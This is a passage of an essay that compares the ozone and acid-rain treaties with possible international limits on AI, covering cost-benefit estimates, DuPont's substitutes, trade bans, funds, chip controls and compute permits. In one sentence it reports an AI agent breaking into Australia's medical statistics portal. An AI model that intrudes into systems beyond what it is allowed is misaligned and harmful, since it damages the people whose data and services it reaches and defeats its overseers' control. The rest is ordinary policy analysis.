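Pushers are expected to demand strict limits and draggers to resist them, with the other two groups in between. To test this on ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates. For acid rain, they used maps of critical loads and estimates of each country's cost of removing sulphur.

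Their later summary, *National Self-interest* (2002), reports that the predictions for ozone were largely right. For acid rain, the table correctly identified the pushers, but most other countries were passive whichever group they belonged to. The test had to use 1991 data to explain decisions from the mid-1980s, and it treated each state as a single actor. Margaret Thatcher personally overruled her environment department on the first Sulphur Protocol, which no table of national costs could have predicted. When another researcher, Rowlands, applied the method to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as expected, compared with about eight if he had guessed at random among his three possible responses.

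### What the ozone layer was worth to the United States

Economists often treat pollution as a free-rider problem, and Jehn (2026) writes that before the Montreal Protocol many economists doubted that countries could solve such a problem on a global scale. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees with this reading of the ozone case. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) he reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

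| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries join the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained a great deal from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so it had no reason to free ride. Most of the benefits were to health. Without controls, the EPA expected more than five million Americans to die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss. It expected a 50% cut in CFCs to reduce that number to 200,000.

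The estimates are open to question. A 1997 Canadian study estimated that 333,500 skin cancer deaths would be avoided worldwide by 2060, so much of the American benefit must come either from the century after 2060 or from more pessimistic assumptions. The EPA's result also depended on a low discount rate, which gives future lives nearly as much weight as present ones. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, acting alone would still have been worth $27 billion, against a cost of $21 billion.

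The cost-benefit estimates seem to have mattered inside the US government. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strong controls and the EPA favoured them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, helped settle the argument. In a response to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw criticises cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and suggests that governments may act for other reasons.

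Britain is harder for Sunstein to explain than the United States. Its government resisted cuts in 1987 but supported a complete phase-out by 1990, although the country's climate and its people's vulnerability to sun damage had not changed. In that time the scientific evidence had changed, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's main CFC producer, had come to see a market in substitutes.

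Even the United States needed other countries to cut CFCs in the long run. The EPA expected the ozone layer to lose 50% by 2100 with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty. Poorer countries were going to use far more CFCs as they grew richer, so American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage. Many of those countries had less to fear, since skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin. They would not have joined a treaty that relied on each country's own calculation of its interests.

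### West Germany's forests

West Germany went from resisting controls on acid rain to pushing for them within about two years. In 1981 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on dying forests. The agriculture ministry estimated that 8% of the forest was damaged in 1982, 34% in 1983 and 50% in 1984. Trees rarely sicken that fast, and much of the increase probably came from how foresters counted damage. Wettestad reports that German scientists knew the early surveys lacked scientific validity but did not oppose new controls, because they believed in acting before the proof was complete. The share of forest with moderate or serious damage peaked at 19% in 1985.

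In 1983 the West German government adopted emission rules for about 1,500 power stations, at a cost of around 21 billion marks. Estimates of forest damage ranged from 10 to 40 billion marks a year. At the lower figure, the equipment would have paid for itself in a little over two years, though Wettestad notes that people disputed the damage estimates much more than the costs.

Politics made the decision easier. The Green party was taking votes from the established parties, private owners held over a third of the forest, and hunters joined the protests. The electricity companies were profitable and could afford the work. About half the pollution came from abroad, which gave the West German government a reason to press its neighbours to cut emissions too. Europe-wide rules would also impose the same costs on German industry's competitors.

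The forests did not die, so the damage that changed West German policy was partly imagined. The German case therefore supports both explanations. The government acted on its interests, as the table predicts, but reports of damage had changed what it thought those interests were. In their later summary, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that what counts is a scientifically informed perception of risk.

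### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, when American consumers were already giving up spray cans. In 1986 it broke with the rest of the industry by publicly supporting an international cap on CFCs, and it revived the research. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont's budget for substitutes was over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

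The timing is evidence against European officials' suspicion that American companies had secretly developed the CFC replacements and wanted a treaty to create customers for them. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a, the leading substitute in refrigeration, on a commercial scale before 1993, and DuPont moved its date up to the end of 1990 only after the treaty was in place. Sunstein considers DuPont's motives unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company cared about its reputation and probably expected to beat foreign rivals to the new products. In Haas's view, its managers had also listened to the scientists.

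Whatever its motive, DuPont could profit from the ban. It also wanted the ban to cover as many countries as possible, so that CFC production would not move to countries outside the treaty. Falkner argues that companies then set the pace of the phase-out, because governments never seriously considered doing the research themselves and depended on industry to tell them what was feasible.

That dependence caused problems. DuPont invested in both HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. American and European governments then took different positions on how soon to restrict HCFCs. Scientists had warned as early as 1988 that one of the HCFCs might prove unacceptable, but officials largely ignored them because they wanted replacements quickly. Treaty members later had to phase out HCFCs and cut HFCs as well.

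### Trade rules, ten years' grace and a fund

The Montreal Protocol still needed countries with little to gain from protecting the ozone layer to join. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, let developing countries delay their cuts, and helped pay for those cuts.

To pressure countries to join, the ozone treaty barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that had not joined. Suppose a country makes refrigerators and saves $10 million a year by keeping its cheap CFCs, but would lose $20 million a year if it could not export to anyone. When treaty members are 30% of its customers, staying out costs it $6 million in lost exports, so it still saves money by not joining. When they reach 60%, staying out costs it $12 million, so it does better to join. Its own market then closes to the remaining outsiders, which makes it more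 expensive for the next country to refuse.

Governments often fail to carry out threats that hurt themselves, but carrying out this one would have helped the countries making it. Without the ban, factories could have moved outside the treaty and undercut the members' companies. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that this made the threat so believable that members never had to carry it out. He contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, under which a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a looser one and cancel the penalty.

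The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person increase their use up to a set level for ten years before cutting it. China and India had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. But after the delay, developing countries had to reach the same final limit as rich ones. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from cuts altogether. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* describes the backlash in the United States, where politicians saw that China could go on burning coal while American companies paid to cut back.

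The money came from the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in 1990. Rich countries pay into it according to the UN's budget scale, and it covers the extra cost of complying. If a factory needs $3 million of new equipment and would have spent $1 million on replacements anyway, the fund can pay the other $2 million.

The fund's executive committee has seven developing countries, which receive money, and seven industrial countries, which contribute it. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so even if all seven donors agree, they need the votes of four recipients. Four donors can also block a project that every recipient wants. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, with nearly $1 billion more budgeted for 2024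 to 2026. Contributions have averaged about $150 million a year, which is tiny compared with the benefits the EPA had calculated for the United States alone.

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the other members agreed to pay. The trade ban, in the text since 1987, had not been enough to bring them in. The Stimson Center notes that India also worried about depending on foreign technology, while rich countries worried about their patents. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta add that such payments work best when they are small compared with the donor's wealth and large compared with the recipient's.

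### Two Asian agreements without those incentives

The Acid Deposition Monitoring Network in East Asia took much from EMEP. Its members run their own stations, use common methods and send their data to a centre in Niigata, Japan. The Japanese government promoted the network and for years paid the largest share of the joint costs. But the document that members adopted in 2010 to strengthen the network is not legally binding, and they have never agreed on a source-receptor matrix.

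Measurements of who pollutes whom have been politically awkward. China, Japan and South Korea study the question in a separate project, and in 2019 their scientists reported that about a third of the fine particles in three South Korean cities came from China. They had planned to publish a year earlier, but China objected.

China then cut its sulphur emissions anyway. Satellite measurements suggest that they fell by about three-quarters in the decade after 2007, as the government made power stations clean their smoke. Its main reasons were domestic, since smog was making people ill in Chinese cities. This fits the interest explanation well, and there is little sign that the network contributed much to the cuts. Haas could reply that the region's scientists shared data but did not agree on who was responsible, and had little influence on energy policy.

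Smoke from burning forest and peat in Indonesia is a harder problem. Landowners and plantation companies use fire because it is the cheapest way to clear land, and in bad years the smoke drifts over Singapore and Malaysia for weeks. After severe fires in 1997 and 1998, the ten members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, signed an agreement on transboundary haze in 2002. It took effect the following year without Indonesia. Indonesia's parliament approved it only in September 2014, and some of the worst fires on record burned the next year.

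Governments knew about the fires, because satellites detect them within hours and a regional centre in Singapore publishes the results. The agreement requires members to prevent and respond to fires, but it has no trade penalty, leaves disputes to negotiation, and makes contributions to its fund voluntary.

The fires also harmed Indonesia. The World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost the country about $16 billion, and far more people fell ill there than in Singapore. The companies that saved money by burning did not pay those costs, and some of them had Malaysian or Singaporean owners. Stopping the fires would have been in Indonesia's overall interest, but local officials and companies weighed their own interests, and no outside incentive was large enough to change their decisions.

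### Who gains from holding back on AI

Countries with no advanced AI developers are the closest to pushers. They are exposed to fraud, hacking and accidents that start elsewhere, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent broke into its medical statistics portal. They would give up little by agreeing to limits, though they also have little AI development of their own to limit. The United States and China are exposed too, but strict limits would be expensive for them. They are either intermediates or draggers, depending on how dangerous they believe AI is.

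That belief matters because it determines whether monitoring would be enough. Take two rival governments, A and B, that can each press ahead with more powerful AI or hold back. The table ranks the outcomes for A, with 4 as the best:

| Outcome | If A mainly wants to lead | If A mainly fears disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only A presses ahead | 4 | 3 |
| Both press ahead | 2 | 2 |
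| Only A holds back | 1 | 1 |

A government that mainly fears an AI disaster wants to hold back on AI development as long as its rival does. Reliable monitoring could be enough to secure its cooperation, since it worries that the other side is cheating. A government that mainly wants to lead does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does, and monitoring that shows the rival has stopped gives it a reason to speed up. To win its cooperation, an agreement would have to offer it benefits or threaten it with penalties, as the ozone treaty's members did with China and India.

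In 1987 the American government stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Governments deciding whether to limit AI face a harder choice, because a country's lead in AI loses value when others catch up. Part of that value is military, whereas no country gained a military advantage by emitting more sulphur dioxide. AI companies also have more to lose, since CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI.

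Scientists may be able to move governments from the first column to the second, as reports of dying trees moved West Germany. The heads of AI companies have already said some of this, most recently when Altman and Brockman proposed common limits. But a government can accept AI is dangerous and still believe its rival's AI is the greater danger.

The biggest difference between ozone and AI is the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator cools just as well with HFC-134a as with CFC-12, and customers hardly noticed the change. AI developers can exclude instructions for making pathogens from a model's training data, and most customers would not miss them, but the same customers pay for many of the other skills that worry governments. A company that learned to make highly skilled agents reliably controllable might gain from strict rules, as DuPont did, and would have reason to lobby for them.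 Regulators would then depend on that company to tell them what was possible, as governments depended on producers when regulating HCFCs.

Models with openly released weights make holding back even less attractive. If one country's developers stop at some level of capability and others publish a model above it, the cautious country loses the profit but still faces the risk. Poorer countries also have the same reason to want free models that they once had to want cheap refrigeration.

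### Chips in place of CFCs

In an exchange on Tom Dlal's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant calls the ozone layer "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading guide to AI. Few factories made CFCs, and the chemicals were easy to replace. Another participant replies that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of companies in one country. That is an overstatement, since Chinese companies also build advanced models, but the industry is still concentrated. The Stimson Center cites a count of 15 manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began, whereas sulphur and nitrogen oxides came from thousands of chimneys and millions of cars. Frontier AI and the chips it runs on are much closer to CFCs in this respect.

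Barrett agrees with the sceptic that the starting conditions for ozone were "unusually favourable", but he argues that the problem looks easy only in hindsight and that the treaty's design made a large difference.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling chips to prevent dangerous training runs. Governments in the main chip-making countries would set production quotas, license exports and limit how many chips each buyer could have. A company or country that broke the rules could lose access to chip design software and to the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the most advanced chips. The paper compares this plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the 191 members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

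Like the ozone trade ban, withholding chips from states outside an agreement would both punish them and reduce their ability to do harm. Withholding safety tools would be a poor penalty, because states with worse safeguards are more dangerous to everyone.

The United States already limits chip sales to China. Countries could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty, but China has no treaty to join that would end the chip controls. The controls therefore give China a reason to build its own chips but no reason to accept limits on AI. The more it succeeds in building chips, the less it will gain from an offer of American ones.

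Market access could be a second incentive. Members could bar companies from selling AI services in their countries unless the companies' governments had joined. This would matter to any developer that wanted foreign customers, but it would miss much of the trade. The ozone negotiators meant to ban products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Their experts found that this was not feasible. Most of the value of AI would cross borders in a similar way, in software, designs and research that carry no reliable sign of which model helped make them.

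A fund could pay for testing institutes, secure computing and access to advanced models in countries that cannot afford them. That might bring in dozens of governments, and it would be cheap. But the fund could not buy restraint from the United States or China, because no donor could make a payment that is large by their standards.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests another way to share the cost, through permits for computing power that companies could trade. Inspectors would make random checks, and penalties would rise for repeat offenders, so that obeying costs less than cheating. If a forbidden training run is worth $500 million to a company and inspectors catch one in ten, the fine must exceed $5 billion to deter it. A government might impose that on a company, but it is hard to imagine one government collecting it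 from another.

A grace period would be the hardest incentive to copy. The ozone treaty's grace period let poorer countries catch up in refrigeration, which did rich countries no strategic harm. A grace period in an AI treaty would give China time to catch up, which is what Washington fears. Limits that applied at once would lock in an American lead, which Beijing would not accept.

Some of this pessimism may come from misjudging China. The essay *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many climate campaigners saw China as an obstacle for years, with good reason. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The essay says people are making the same mistake about AI. The example is encouraging, but China's change on energy came with an industry it could lead. For AI, the nearest equivalent is access to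 the best chips. The United States could make that access conditional on inspections and shared limits, and the offer would be worth most while Chinese companies cannot make equally good chips.
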